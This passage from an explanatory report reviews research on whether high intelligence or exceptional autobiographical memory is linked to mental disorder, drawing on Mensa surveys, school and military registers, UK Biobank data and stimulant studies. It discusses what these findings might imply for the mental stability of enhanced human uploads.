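| Social anxiety | 0.90 | 1.15 |
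| Attention deficit disorders | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Environmental allergies | 3.13 | 0.91 |
| Asthma | 2.08 | 1.26 |
| Autoimmune disease | 1.84 | 1.23 |

Depression and generalised anxiety were again far more common than expected. About 17% of the European members had a diagnosis of depression, against 3.9% of the general population. Autism was also more common, at 2.1% against 0.9%, as were chronic fatigue syndrome and irritable bowel syndrome. But attention disorders were no longer more common than expected, and none of the immune conditions differed reliably from the general rate. Fries and colleagues concluded that the proposed immune mechanism could not by itself explain the pattern.

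Fries and colleagues also measured overexcitability with a standard questionnaire. People with higher scores had slightly more diagnosed conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 (1 would be perfect). Emotionality, an ordinary personality trait, was more strongly correlated with the number of conditions, at 0.22. The researchers suggest no longer using the word "overexcitabilities" to describe these health problems.

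The number of conditions did not differ between members in the top 1% and those who had only just reached the top 2%. If intelligence itself did the harm, the higher group might be expected to have more. This is a weak test, because a third of the members could not remember their score and the two bands are close together.

The same survey also found that members had much lower rates of some physical complaints. Only 11% had diagnosed back pain, against a comparison rate of 46%, and 1.8% had vertigo, against 15.8%. High intelligence surely doesn't prevent three quarters of all back pain. More likely, the population studies defined or asked about these complaints differently, and the same kind of mismatch can also make a rate look too high. Small numbers also make some of the risk ratios unreliable. One member had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a rare disease of the nerves that control movement,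 and that single case produced a risk ratio of 18.

Fries and colleagues warn that Mensa members are unlikely to represent other gifted people, since the society does not appeal equally to all of them and many never apply. The elevated rates might therefore reflect who joins Mensa.

### How joining can double a rate

Mensa may attract people with psychological disorders. If 10% of very able people have a certain disorder and it makes them twice as likely to join, about 18% of members will have it, even if high intelligence does not cause it.

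In general, if a share *p* of able people have a disorder and it makes them *r* times as likely to join, the share among members is

*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how strong the selection would have to be to produce a given result. In the American survey, people with an anxiety disorder would need to be 2.0 times as likely to end up in the sample as people without one, and people with a mood disorder 3.5 times as likely. In the European survey, people with depression would need to be about 5 times as likely.

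Selection alone could plausibly produce a twofold difference, but a fivefold one is harder to believe. Selection could have acted twice, however, because members first joined the society and then chose to answer a long health questionnaire. The analysis includes only about one in fifteen American members. If a mood disorder made people 1.9 times as likely to join and 1.9 times as likely to reply, the two effects would multiply to about 3.6, enough to explain the whole American excess. Differences in how the surveys asked about depression could also account for some of the excess.

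Troubled people might also be more likely to end up in Mensa because of how children come to be tested. Psychologists who assess an unhappy child often give an intelligence test, and Mensa accepts scores from earlier professional tests. A contented child with the same ability may never be tested.

Karpinski and colleagues replied that they knew of no data suggesting that Mensa members were unrepresentative of able people. They also had no data showing that members were representative, and they proposed repeating the work in universities or the military. The arithmetic shows only that selection could produce these rates. To find out whether it did, researchers have to test everyone in some population and then look at those who score highest.

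### Testing every pupil in the class

*High Cognitive Ability and Mental Health* (Lavrijsen and Verschueren, 2023) studied 3,409 pupils from 27 schools in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The pupils, whose average age was twelve and a half, took a two-hour intelligence test in class and answered questions about their self-esteem, worries, emotional problems, behaviour and attention. Their parents also rated the last three.

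The researchers compared 1,754 pupils with IQs between 90 and 110 with 272 pupils between 120 and 130 and 127 pupils at 130 or above. The highest-IQ group worried as much as the average group and had about the same level of emotional problems. They thought slightly better of themselves and reported fewer conduct problems. Their parents reported much the same.

In the same schools, the parents of 82 pupils said that an earlier test had identified their child as gifted. These pupils reported more worry, more emotional problems and lower self-esteem than their classmates. Researchers who had recruited only children already labelled as gifted would have concluded that gifted children are troubled, although the pupils who scored highest on the study's own test were not.

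Lavrijsen and Verschueren offer two explanations. Flanders has no routine ability testing, so the children who get tested and labelled tend to be those already struggling. Alternatively, the label may harm children by making them feel different or afraid of disappointing people. The study measured everyone only once, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, high ability does not cause the problems by itself.

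We can compare the size of the effect with the American figures if we assume that emotional problems follow a bell curve and that the worst-off 9.5% of people count as ill. Raising that share to 26.8%, as in the Mensa survey, would take a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations towards more problems. The pupils above 130 differed from average by 0.06 standard deviations. The labelled pupils differed from the others by 0.38, which would raise the share from 9.5% to nearly 18%. This roughly compares Belgian children's answers with American adults' diagnoses, but the contrast is large.

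The Flemish study also answers an objection that Karpinski and colleagues had already raised. They argued that most favourable studies cover only people up to one standard deviation above the mean, and so would miss a rise in illness among the top 2%, and that studies based on hospital records miss milder illness. The Flemish study included people with IQs above 130 and covered mild problems, and still found no rise. Its main weakness is its participants' age, because depression and other serious disorders often begin after age twelve.

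### Reviews and long follow-ups of gifted children

The Flemish result is typical. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* (Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier, 2023) reviewed 240 articles, mostly about people aged 6 to 18. Research suggests that gifted children are no more anxious than others, and one large study, which compared 584 gifted children and adolescents with 4,923 others, found lower anxiety scores in the gifted group. Yet in a French survey described in the paper, 96% of the adults who replied, recruited through a Facebook group about giftedness, believed that gifted children are more anxious. In a review of six studies of depression, five found no difference between gifted children and their peers, while the sixth, with only 23 children in each group, found more depression in the gifted group. The few studies of suicidal thoughts also found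 no difference.

The review also has a selection problem. Tourreix and colleagues excluded 73 studies of gifted children who also had a condition such as autism, an attention disorder or a learning disability, to isolate the effect of giftedness. If high ability and those conditions tend to occur together, excluding these studies would remove some of the evidence. Many of the remaining studies were small, or recruited from special programmes whose pupils may be unusually well adjusted or unusually unhappy.

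To learn whether well-adjusted children become unstable adults, researchers have to follow them over time. In the best-known study of this kind, the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 high-scoring Californian children in 1921, and the project continued into their old age. Terman reported that they were on the whole at least as healthy and well adjusted as other people. But he found most of his candidates by asking teachers to name their brightest pupils, and Lavrijsen and Verschueren warn that teachers' nominations can favour well-adjusted children.

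The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth relied on test scores instead. Researchers founded it in 1971 and planned to follow more than 5,000 people for 50 years, as *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes. Four of its five groups were children who took the SAT, an American exam for much older students, at about twelve or thirteen. A test that hard can separate the exceptional from the very able, because both groups would get nearly full marks on a test for their own age.

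The study's best-known results concern achievement. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* reports that children identified by the talent searches earned doctorates at 50 times the general rate. This makes widespread, disabling illness among them unlikely, but a person can finish a doctorate while depressed. The fifth group provides even weaker evidence about stability because it consisted of top graduate students in science and engineering, which excluded anyone whose breakdown had ended their studies.

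*What Happened to the Participants of the Math Olympiad 1971* describes how researchers once saw precocious young people as weak and "emotionally labile" but came to see them as effective and resilient. Bipolar disorder may be an exception. Two cohort studies linked it to high ability or top school marks, though this evidence comes from population records.

### Children at the far end of the scale

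The most extreme scorers are of particular interest because an enhanced upload would differ from its original by more than a child with an IQ of 130 differs from the average. Lavrijsen and Verschueren point out that about one child in 2,000 scores above 150, so even their sample would have contained only one or two.

Tourreix and colleagues found only one study that compared depression in highly gifted, gifted and other young people. Its author found no difference, but the highly gifted group had 32 members, selected by exam results. A later set of case studies suggested that highly gifted children were more likely to be depressed. Children usually become case studies because someone is worried about them, so Tourreix and colleagues draw no conclusion.

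Some research on friendship supports the idea of a "socially optimal intelligence", above which being cleverer makes it harder to get on with others. The idea goes back to the American psychologist Leta Hollingworth, whose 1942 book described twelve children with IQs above 180. The test she used divided a child's mental age by their real age, which produced such scores more often than the modern scale does. Hollingworth thought such children struggled to find companions because their interests and vocabulary were so different from those of other children their age.

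Twelve children are too few to establish a rate of serious loneliness. If one child in ten were seriously lonely regardless of ability, a group of twelve would include three or more such children about 11% of the time. Later studies disagree with one another. One found that highly gifted pupils were as well adjusted socially overall as moderately gifted ones, though a somewhat larger minority of the highly gifted may have had real trouble making friends.

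Hollingworth's explanation would matter for uploads even if the effect were small in children. She attributed the difficulty to having nobody similar to talk to, rather than to anything wrong with the child's brain. The first upload of its kind would be more isolated in this way than any child has been. Other uploads with similar abilities might help it more than any change to its network would.

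### People who remember almost every day

IQ measures a mixture of abilities, and none of the people in these studies has a memory vastly larger than normal. The nearest human example is highly superior autobiographical memory. People who have it can recall specific events from nearly every day since childhood, usually with the day of the week, without the memory tricks that memory competitors use.

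The first modern case of highly superior autobiographical memory was a woman known as AJ, whom researchers in California described in 2006. She had written to them at the age of 34 about a memory she called "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". According to UC Irvine's *Scientific Reports on Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, her remembering "dominates her life". *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 20 studies, reports that she took medication for anxiety, had periods of depression, had phobias and needed things to be in order.

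Since then, researchers have identified almost a hundred more people with the ability. The first group study, *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues, 2012), screened 115 adults who claimed to have such a memory. The first round was a telephone quiz in which they had to date public events and name events that had happened on given dates. In the second, a computer picked ten random dates since the person's fifteenth birthday, and for each the person had to name the weekday, a checkable event from around that time, and something they had done themselves. Thirty-one people passed both rounds, and eleven of them, including AJ, came to the laboratory.

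On most standard memory tests, such as learning word pairs or repeating strings of digits, the eleven did about as well as other people. Their advantage was largely confined to their own past and the public events they had lived through. Solomon Shereshevskii was almost the reverse: he could memorise vast amounts of meaningless material but described living his personal life "as in a haze". Neither he nor AJ had the all-round better memory that an engineer might hope to give an upload.

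The clearest psychological finding is a tendency towards obsession. According to Talbot and colleagues, nine of the eleven people in the 2012 study reported traits such as hoarding things or avoiding germs, and the group scored higher than ordinary volunteers on a questionnaire about obsessional symptoms, though their depression symptoms were minimal on average. In a later study of 30 people, the average obsession score was 31.75, close to the 33.3 typical of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A third group, of eight people, scored higher on average than 92% of people on a different measure of obsessive and compulsive symptoms. The pattern appeared in several groups and on different questionnaires, although a high score is not a diagnosis.

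Individual cases vary much more. Of the six people with detailed case studies, three, including AJ, had a history of depression and anxiety, and one of these three also had autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Two others, a 20-year-old man and a man tested at 75 and again at 80, had no psychiatric symptoms. The sixth was blind, and the review lists no psychiatric problems for him. An extraordinary memory for one's own life can therefore exist in a healthy mind, and in at least one case it lasted into old age.

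The obsessive traits might result from the memory or produce it. Someone who compulsively goes over each day, and keeps everything connected with it, would probably remember it better. Two findings in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (LePort, Stark and colleagues, 2016) fit this explanation. People with the ability recalled no more than others did a week after events, and did better only at longer delays, so they seem to take in about as much as anyone else but forget less of it. The consistency of their recall was also related to how obsessive they were. However, they mostly describe their memories as coming automatically, without effort or practice, and the correlation doesn't show which causes which.

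Selection may exaggerate the link too. Most of these people came to researchers' attention because they, or someone on their behalf, wrote in to report an unusual memory. People who are preoccupied with dates or exhausted by remembering have more reason to write than people who find the ability mildly useful. The ability also usually appears in late childhood, so these people have had decades to get used to it, unlike a suddenly enhanced upload.

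Researchers do not yet know how most people with highly superior autobiographical memory avoid being overwhelmed by it. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* that these people also have unusually strong inhibition, the mental control that keeps unwanted memories out of awareness, and set out to test this in one man and a comparison group. If the hypothesis is right, strong inhibition offsets exceptional memory in healthy people with the ability, and operators who gave an upload perfect recall of its past would have to strengthen its inhibition as well. Otherwise, the upload might find its memory as exhausting as AJ found hers.

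## Population records of intelligence and mental disorder

Unlike the Flemish schools study, Nordic records cover illness in adults, and they avoid the selection problem of the Mensa surveys. Norway and Sweden once tested nearly every young man for military service, and their health registers show which of them later became ill.

### Norwegian men from 18 to 40

Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, followed 272,351 Norwegian men born between 1970 and 1979. The law required them to attend the armed forces' selection procedure, and 95.9% of those born in Norway and still alive did so. Most took its cognitive tests in the year they turned 18. They had 20 minutes for 36 visual puzzles, 8 minutes for 54 vocabulary questions and 25 minutes for 30 number problems.

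The armed forces turned each man's results into a score from 1 to 9. A score of 5 centres on an IQ of 100, and each step is 7.5 IQ points. A score of 9 covers everyone above the 96th percentile, an IQ of roughly 126 or more.

Nordmo and colleagues then checked doctors' records from when the men were between 36 and 40 for psychiatric diagnoses, sleep problems, and abuse of alcohol or drugs. About 19% of the men had at least one of these recorded, most often depression (9.1%). The share fell steadily from 30% in the lowest ability band to 10% in the highest, band 9. Men in band 9 also had the lowest rate of each common disorder, so there was no sign of the increase that the "hyper brain" theory predicts among very intelligent people.

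Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of having a disorder by about 0.84, so the eight steps from bottom to top multiplied them by 0.84⁸, or about 0.25. A 30% risk is odds of 0.43, and about a quarter of that is odds of 0.106, or a risk of 9.6%. This is very close to the observed 10%, so a single ratio describes the whole slope quite well.

More intelligent men may be less willing to see a doctor about their moods, and Nordmo and colleagues can't rule this out. But the reluctance would have to be very strong to produce these figures. If men in band 9 were really ill as often as the average man, about half of those who would normally have been diagnosed must have been missed. In Norway, 99.1% of the population consulted a family doctor at least once between 2006 and 2019.

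The five-year window is a more serious limitation. A man who had a breakdown at 22 and recovered by 30 counts as healthy, so the study can't show how often intelligent men fall ill over a lifetime. It also covers only men, in a rich country with a generous welfare system.

### Comparing brothers

Boys who score well tend to come from better-off homes, and a secure childhood might protect them whatever their scores. When Nordmo and colleagues adjusted for the parents' education and income, the odds ratio per band rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. But income and education don't capture everything about a home, so the researchers also compared 87,583 men who had at least one full brother in the study.

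This method replaces each man's score with its difference from the average of the brothers in his family. If one brother scored in band 7 and the other in band 3, their average is 5, so they count as +2 and −2, just as two brothers from a poorer family who scored 5 and 1 would. If the lower-scoring brother is more often the one who becomes ill, their parents' income can't be the reason, because both brothers grew up with it.

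Among brothers, the odds ratio was 0.90 per band after adjusting for each brother's education, compared with 0.88 for all the men after a similar adjustment. Growing up in a particular family therefore explains very little of the link. For anxiety disorders, both ratios were 0.87. For post-traumatic stress and personality disorders, the link was weaker among brothers and could have been due to chance.

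Comparing brothers may even understate the effect of ability. Brothers usually have similar abilities, so a bad night's sleep before the test accounts for a larger share of the score gap between two brothers than of the gap between two strangers.

It leaves other explanations open, though. Full brothers share only about half of the genetic variation between people, so genes that only one brother has could affect both his test score and his moods. Something may also have happened to only one of them, such as a head injury. And if a boy was already becoming ill at 17, the illness may have lowered his score.

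Risk also varied with schooling. Among men with low ability who had left school after the compulsory years, 37.8% had a disorder, compared with 8.5% of men with high ability and a master's degree. Low ability also went with a larger increase in risk among men with little education than among graduates. Nordmo and colleagues suggest that low ability could lead to disorder indirectly, through the stress of repeatedly falling short, worse jobs and neighbourhoods, and less effective treatment.

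Finnish records show a similar pattern for school marks, in women as well as men. *School achievement in adolescence and the risk of mental disorders* covers all 1,070,880 people born in Finland between 1980 and 2000 and includes a comparison of full siblings. Pupils with better marks were less likely to be diagnosed later by specialist services, for every kind of disorder except eating disorders, which were more common among them. Marks reflect diligence as well as ability, and perfectionism might both improve marks and increase the risk of an eating disorder. If so, the exception would be a reason for caution about increasing an upload's drive to do well, rather than its intelligence.

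### High scorers in the UK Biobank

Norway's top band begins a little below the level needed to join Mensa. *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) used a higher cutoff. The study drew on the UK Biobank, a research database on more than 500,000 British volunteers who were between 40 and 69 when they joined. The researchers used the volunteers' results on a set of mental tests to estimate their general intelligence relative to people of the same age in the whole UK population. They compared 16,137 people who were at least two standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of at least 130, with 236,273 people who were within two standard deviations of it. The "average" group is therefore very broad, with IQs from about 70 to 130.

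The high scorers had less general anxiety (odds ratio 0.69) and less post-traumatic stress disorder (odds ratio 0.67). If 10 in 100 people in the average group had general anxiety, an odds ratio of 0.69 would mean that about 7 in 100 high scorers had it. Williams and colleagues found no reliable difference in the other mental disorders they examined. The high scorers were also slightly less neurotic and less likely to feel socially isolated, which counts against the idea that being much cleverer than those around them makes people lonely, at least for adults with IQs around 130.

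Williams and colleagues think the high scorers may have had less post-traumatic stress disorder partly because they had experienced less trauma, without which nobody develops the disorder. They were less likely to have suffered abuse in childhood (odds ratio 0.62) or serious stress as adults (0.69). If so, many of them avoided the disorder because they had led safer lives rather than because they were more resilient, and an upload would not get a safer life just by becoming more intelligent.

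The study only partly supports the theory that intelligence upsets the immune system. High scorers had more eczema, food allergies and other allergies, but not more asthma or hay fever, which were both unusually common among the American Mensa members.

UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population and live in less deprived areas. They also score higher on intelligence tests, with 6.2% of the people analysed in the high group, compared with about 2.3% under a bell curve. Williams and colleagues argue that this should not affect their comparison, because they defined each disorder in the same way for both groups. Their argument holds only if illness discourages high scorers and average scorers from volunteering to the same degree. Suppose that 20% of each group is ill, and that being ill halves a person's chance of volunteering. The odds of illness among volunteers are then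 halved in both groups, so the odds ratio stays at 1. But if illness discourages only the high scorers, their rate among volunteers drops to 11% while the average group's stays at 20%, and intelligence falsely appears protective.

The volunteers also took their tests in middle age, often long after any disorder had begun, so years of anxiety could have lowered some of their scores. The Norwegian men were tested about two decades before the diagnoses that Nordmo and colleagues counted, and very few of them could avoid taking part. The Norwegian study is stronger on timing and participation, while the UK Biobank adds women, older people and a purer group of high scorers.

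Williams and colleagues had too few cases of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and eating disorders for their statistical models to work properly, and they advise caution about those results. Their failure to find a difference in bipolar disorder is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. This gap matters because bipolar disorder is the one condition for which other researchers have found a credible hint of extra risk.

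### Is bipolar disorder an exception?

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania, when they are elated or irritable, need little sleep and often act recklessly, and most also have periods of depression. Part of the evidence that the disorder is more common in clever people comes from just eight members of the Dunedin study, which has followed about a thousand New Zealanders since their birth in 1972 and 1973. The eight, who all developed mania, had done unusually well on IQ tests as children, whereas those who developed depression, anxiety or schizophrenia had tended to do worse than average. Tourreix and colleagues give the size of the effect for mania as 1.28 standard deviations, or about 19 IQ points. That is a large gap, but if one of the eight had scored 40 points lower, their average would have fallen by five points.

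A much larger study, *Excellent school performance at age 16 and risk of adult bipolar disorder* (MacCabe, Lambe and colleagues, 2010), used Swedish school records to follow more than 700,000 pupils who finished compulsory school between 1988 and 1997. Over an average of nine and a half years, 280 of them were hospitalised with bipolar disorder. Pupils whose marks were more than two standard deviations above the mean were hospitalised at 3.8 times the rate of average pupils, and those with the lowest marks at 1.9 times the average rate.

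The ratio of 3.8 is based on 12 cases among 9,427 top pupils. At the average pupil's rate, there would have been three or four. About 13 in 10,000 top pupils became ill enough to be admitted to hospital by their mid-to-late twenties, compared with 3 or 4 in 10,000 average pupils.

MacCabe and colleagues caution that early mania may have raised some pupils' marks, since a teenager on the verge of illness may have unusual energy and confidence. They had already excluded anyone who became ill within a year of the exams. Excluding the second year as well made little difference, but when they also excluded the third, the ratio for top pupils fell from 3.3 (after adjustment for family background) to 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 4.28. An interval that wide suggests only about three of the twelve cases remained. Most of the excess seems to have come from people who became ill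 soon after their exams, whose marks early mania could have raised.

The results for separate subjects don't point clearly to general intelligence either. After adjustment, pupils with the top mark in Swedish had 1.9 times the risk of other pupils, and those with the top mark in music had 1.8 times the risk. The ratios for mathematics (1.3) and physics (1.1) were among the lowest of the subjects studied, and each could have been due to chance. If raw reasoning ability were the cause, these two ratios would probably be higher.

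Gale, Batty and colleagues (2013), in *Is bipolar disorder more common in highly intelligent people?*, used intelligence tests instead of school marks. They followed 1,049,607 Swedish men for an average of 22.6 years after military testing at about 18, excluding anyone who already had a psychiatric disorder. Of these men, 3,174 were hospitalized with bipolar disorder, and the risk fell as intelligence rose, from 0.54% in the lowest of nine bands to 0.24% in the highest.

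Gale and colleagues then looked only at "pure" bipolar disorder, meaning men whose hospital records showed no other mental disorder except depression. The lowest-scoring men still had the highest risk, but risk no longer fell steadily as scores rose. The rates below compare the main high-scoring groups from the two Swedish studies with average performers.

| Study and outcome | High-scoring group | Cases per 10,000, high-scoring | Cases per 10,000, average |
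|---|---|---|---|
| MacCabe and colleagues, bipolar disorder | Marks more than 2 standard deviations above the mean | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Gale and colleagues, any bipolar disorder | Highest of nine IQ bands | 23.6 | 27.6 |
| Gale and colleagues, pure bipolar disorder | Highest of nine IQ bands | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| Gale and colleagues, pure bipolar disorder | Highest of nine bands for verbal ability | 14.9 | 9.9 |

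After adjustment for age and family background, men in the top IQ band had 1.03 times the average risk of pure bipolar disorder, which is practically no difference. Men with the highest verbal ability had 1.34 times the average risk, though the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.83) just includes no effect. Under a stricter definition that also excluded men with separate diagnoses of depression, the increase was 24% for the highest IQ band and 60% for high verbal ability. Even among the most verbally able men, the excess was about five cases in 10,000 over more than two decades.

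Clever men would also be overrepresented among "pure" bipolar cases even if intelligence did nothing to cause mania. Other disorders become rarer as intelligence rises, so a clever man with bipolar disorder is less likely to have a second diagnosis that would remove him from the pure group. In the study, pure cases made up 26% of all bipolar cases in the lowest IQ band, 34% in the middle band and 45% in the highest.

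In the newer Norwegian data, bipolar disorder was slightly less common among more able men, but the link was unusually weak. Each step up the ability scale multiplied the odds by 0.94, or by 0.92 among brothers. Age might partly explain why MacCabe and colleagues' result was different. Their pupils were about 26 on average when the study ended, while the Norwegian diagnoses date from the late thirties. If able people who develop the disorder tend to do so earlier, a study of young adults would find an excess among them that shrinks as others develop it later.

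There is also some evidence that clever people are prone to a milder kind of high mood. *Intellectual Functioning in Offspring of Parents with Bipolar Disorder* (Klimes-Dougan, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an English birth cohort, children with high IQs, especially high verbal IQs, had more manic symptoms as young adults. Such symptoms are much more common than the disorder, though, and they are not all alike.

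Stringaris, Castellanos-Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of manic symptoms in youth*, asked 1,755 European adolescents, aged 14 on average, whether they ever went "abnormally high", and asked their parents the same about them. The symptoms fell into two groups, which the paper called exuberance (being cheerful, energetic and talkative) and undercontrol (being irritable, distractible and inclined to take risks). Exuberant teenagers had higher verbal IQs, and exuberance by itself was not associated with problems at home or at school. Undercontrol was associated with such problems and with more mistakes on a task that required holding back a response, but not with higher IQ. More than half of the adolescents reported going high at least a little, so most of them were clearly not developing an illness that would need hospital care. But if intelligence is linked mainly to exuberance,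 that could help explain why studies of manic symptoms find a link with IQ and large studies of hospital patients mostly don't.

For an upload, distinguishing exuberance from undercontrol might be more useful than the diagnosis. Its operators could reasonably tolerate a spell of unusual energy if the upload could still stop when it meant to. If it lost that ability, they would have reason to intervene, however clever its plans sounded.

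### Shared genes and what they could explain

Intelligence might protect people from mental illness, or the same genes might influence both without either causing the other. If intelligence is protective, increasing an upload's intelligence might help keep it mentally well. If shared genes are responsible, enlarging an upload's working memory would not change those genes' effects on its moods.

If the genes behind bipolar disorder also raised intelligence, the children of people with the disorder should have above-average IQs. About 9% of these children develop the disorder themselves, compared with about 1% of the population. Klimes-Dougan and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of such children, 16 of which reported an overall IQ. Twelve found no significant difference from other children, three found lower scores, and one found higher scores. The study that found higher scores had no control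 group and excluded children with IQs below 70. The studies were small, with a median of 31 children, and life with a seriously ill parent might lower a child's score enough to hide a modest genetic advantage. Still, they don't support the idea that bipolar disorder is linked to higher intelligence.

*Risk for psychiatric and substance use disorders as a function of transitions* uses family data to score almost 2 million young people in Sweden on their family's genetic potential for education. Both these scores and the pupils' progress through school predicted later disorders, though the pattern differed by diagnosis. Relatives usually share homes, money and habits as well as genes, so these scores can't fully separate inheritance from upbringing.

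Researchers can learn more by examining DNA. A genetic correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the DNA variants linked to higher intelligence test scores are also linked to a disorder. A strongly negative value for depression would mean that many variants linked to higher scores were also linked to a lower risk of depression. It would not show whether the variants lowered the risk by making people more intelligent.

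Researchers use Mendelian randomization to test whether higher intelligence lowers the risk of mental disorder. The method treats inheritance as a natural experiment, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives. If people who inherit more of the variants that raise intelligence test scores have fewer disorders, higher intelligence is probably part of the reason, provided the variants don't affect illness in any other way. That condition is hard to meet because a variant that alters how neurons connect could improve someone's reasoning and separately steady their mood.

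Even a flawless study of this kind could not fully predict how enhancement would affect an upload's mental stability, because people grow up with the genetic variants they inherit, while an upload would be enhanced as an adult.

### From differences between people to a change in one mind

Every study that compares people with one another has the same gap. It can describe the differences between them correctly without showing what would happen if one of them changed. Experienced typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, so speed and accuracy go together across an office. But if the manager orders everyone to type 20% faster, they will make more mistakes.

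Let *R*(*c*, *b*) be the risk of a disorder for someone with mental capacity *c* and background *b*, which includes everything else about them, such as their genes, upbringing and job. Register studies compare *R*(*c*₁, *b*₁) with *R*(*c*₂, *b*₂), because people who differ in capacity also differ in other ways. Enhancement would change only *c*, taking one person from *R*(*c*₁, *b*₁) to *R*(*c*₂, *b*₁). Comparing brothers brings *b*₁ and *b*₂ closer together but can't make them equal.

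A further problem with *c* is that the registers record only ranks. If every man in Norway could suddenly hold twice as much in mind, each would be back in his old band once the armed forces had adjusted their scale, and the records would show no change in anyone's intelligence. Some of the benefits of a high score may also depend on rank. A man gets a good job by being more capable than the other applicants, so an upload enhanced along with all its colleagues would gain capacity but not that advantage.

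Band 9 is also too broad to show what happens at the far end of the scale. On the usual bell curve, about 10,900 men in a sample the size of Norway's would fall into this top band, but only about 117 would have an IQ above 150, and about nine above 160. If mental disorder were twice as common above 150, at 20% instead of 10%, the band would have about 12 more cases and its overall rate would rise from 10% to 10.1%, which nobody looking at the results would notice. Even if all nine men above 160 were ill, the rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

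A high intelligence score would also be weak evidence that a particular upload will be stable. In Gale and colleagues' study, if you picked at random one man who was later hospitalized with bipolar disorder and one who wasn't, the patient would have the lower IQ about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the Norwegian study, ability accounted for about 2% of the variation in who had a disorder. Other factors mostly determined how resilient or fragile the biological original was, and a faithful copy would inherit those too.

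AISafety.info's premise that very clever people have more psychological disorders looks wrong for anxiety, and there is no good population evidence for it in most other common conditions. The records don't show that enhanced uploads would be unusually stable either, because that would mean extrapolating beyond any score a person has ever had. An average man's risk is about 19%, and if the Norwegian odds ratio of 0.84 per 7.5 IQ points held without limit, a mind with an "IQ of 250" would have a risk of about 0.7%. But a curve that levelled off at 130 or turned upwards at 150 would fit the same records almost equally well.

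Whether greater intelligence would protect an upload from mental disorder also depends on why more intelligent people tend to stay well. If it is because they can see how to solve their problems, an upload that is better at this might benefit too. But extra processing power would not give an upload the benefits of a safer childhood, longer schooling and better work, if those are the reason.

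## Experiments and treatments that change a living brain

Doctors and researchers routinely change living brains with drugs, electrodes, weak electric currents and, in animals, extra genes. In the best studies, researchers follow the same person before and after the change, unlike in the Nordic registers. In others, they compare patients on different drugs, or modified animals with ordinary ones of the same strain.

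Most of the people who had these treatments were patients, and few if any became much cleverer. A drug that lets a man with Parkinson's disease button his shirt again, for example, restores an ability he had lost. But these treatments show how a working mind reacts when someone alters one part of it, and whether it recovers when they undo the change.

### Stimulants and psychosis

Amphetamine and methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin) treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and some healthy students take them hoping to study better. Both drugs increase the action of dopamine, a chemical that neurons use in movement, attention and reward. Excess dopamine may contribute to psychosis, in which people hear voices, hold delusions or otherwise lose touch with reality.

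Moran, Ongur and colleagues (2019), in *Psychosis with Methylphenidate or Amphetamine in Patients with ADHD*, searched American insurance records for people aged 13 to 25 who had just started one of the two drugs. They left out anyone with a recent record of psychosis or bipolar disorder, and matched each of 110,923 patients on methylphenidate with a similar patient on amphetamine. They counted an episode of psychosis when a doctor newly diagnosed it and the patient received an antipsychotic within 60 days.

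The methylphenidate group had 106 episodes and the amphetamine group had 237. Patients tended to stay on amphetamine longer, so it is fairer to compare rates, which were 1.8 episodes per 1,000 patients treated for a year with methylphenidate and 2.8 with amphetamine. Moran and colleagues estimated that amphetamine carried 1.65 times the risk of methylphenidate. Half of the episodes began more than four months after the first prescription, so a trial of a few weeks would have missed most of them.

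This result fits what the two drugs do to dopamine. Amphetamine makes neurons release about four times as much dopamine as methylphenidate does, while methylphenidate is better at stopping neurons from taking it back up. People with psychotic disorders also release unusually large amounts of dopamine, but their reuptake seems normal. Hidden differences between the patients are a less likely explanation. If cannabis doubled the risk of psychosis, 97% of the amphetamine patients would have to use cannabis to account for the gap, compared with about 36% of people with ADHD who do.

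Everyone in the study took a stimulant, so it can't show how either drug compares with no treatment. That comparison matters because ADHD itself is associated with a higher risk of psychosis. The largest summary of the evidence has the same problem. In *Occurrence of psychosis and bipolar disorder in individuals with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, Salazar de Pablo, Aymerich and colleagues pooled 16 studies of 391,043 people with ADHD who took stimulants, and found that 2.8% developed psychotic symptoms and 3.7% developed bipolar disorder. Results varied widely between studies, and Salazar de Pablo and colleagues say that they cannot establish cause.

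If amphetamine causes psychosis, larger doses should cause more of it. McLean Hospital's *High Doses of Some Prescription Stimulants Tied to Increased Psychosis Risk* (2024) describes a later study led by Moran that compared 1,374 patients admitted with a first episode of psychosis or mania with 2,748 patients admitted for other psychiatric conditions. Patients who had taken amphetamine in the past month had about 2.7 times the odds of psychosis or mania, and at high doses the odds were more than five times as high. There was no significant increase in the odds with methylphenidate. Doctors may have prescribed high doses to people who were already becoming ill, but that wouldn't easily explain why the odds rose significantly with only one of the two drugs.

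Comparing patients with themselves before and after a treatment comes closer to the question about uploads. Bach, Franck and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription psychostimulants, atomoxetine and the risk of psychosis in adults*, followed 3,770 Swedish adults with a history of psychosis who started a stimulant or a related drug. These patients had 493 hospital admissions for psychosis in the six months before starting and 470 in the six months after, a ratio of 0.95. Doctors would expect such patients to relapse, so the result is reassuring. But only 11% started an amphetamine-type drug, and about half were also taking antipsychotics, which could have hidden some of the harm.

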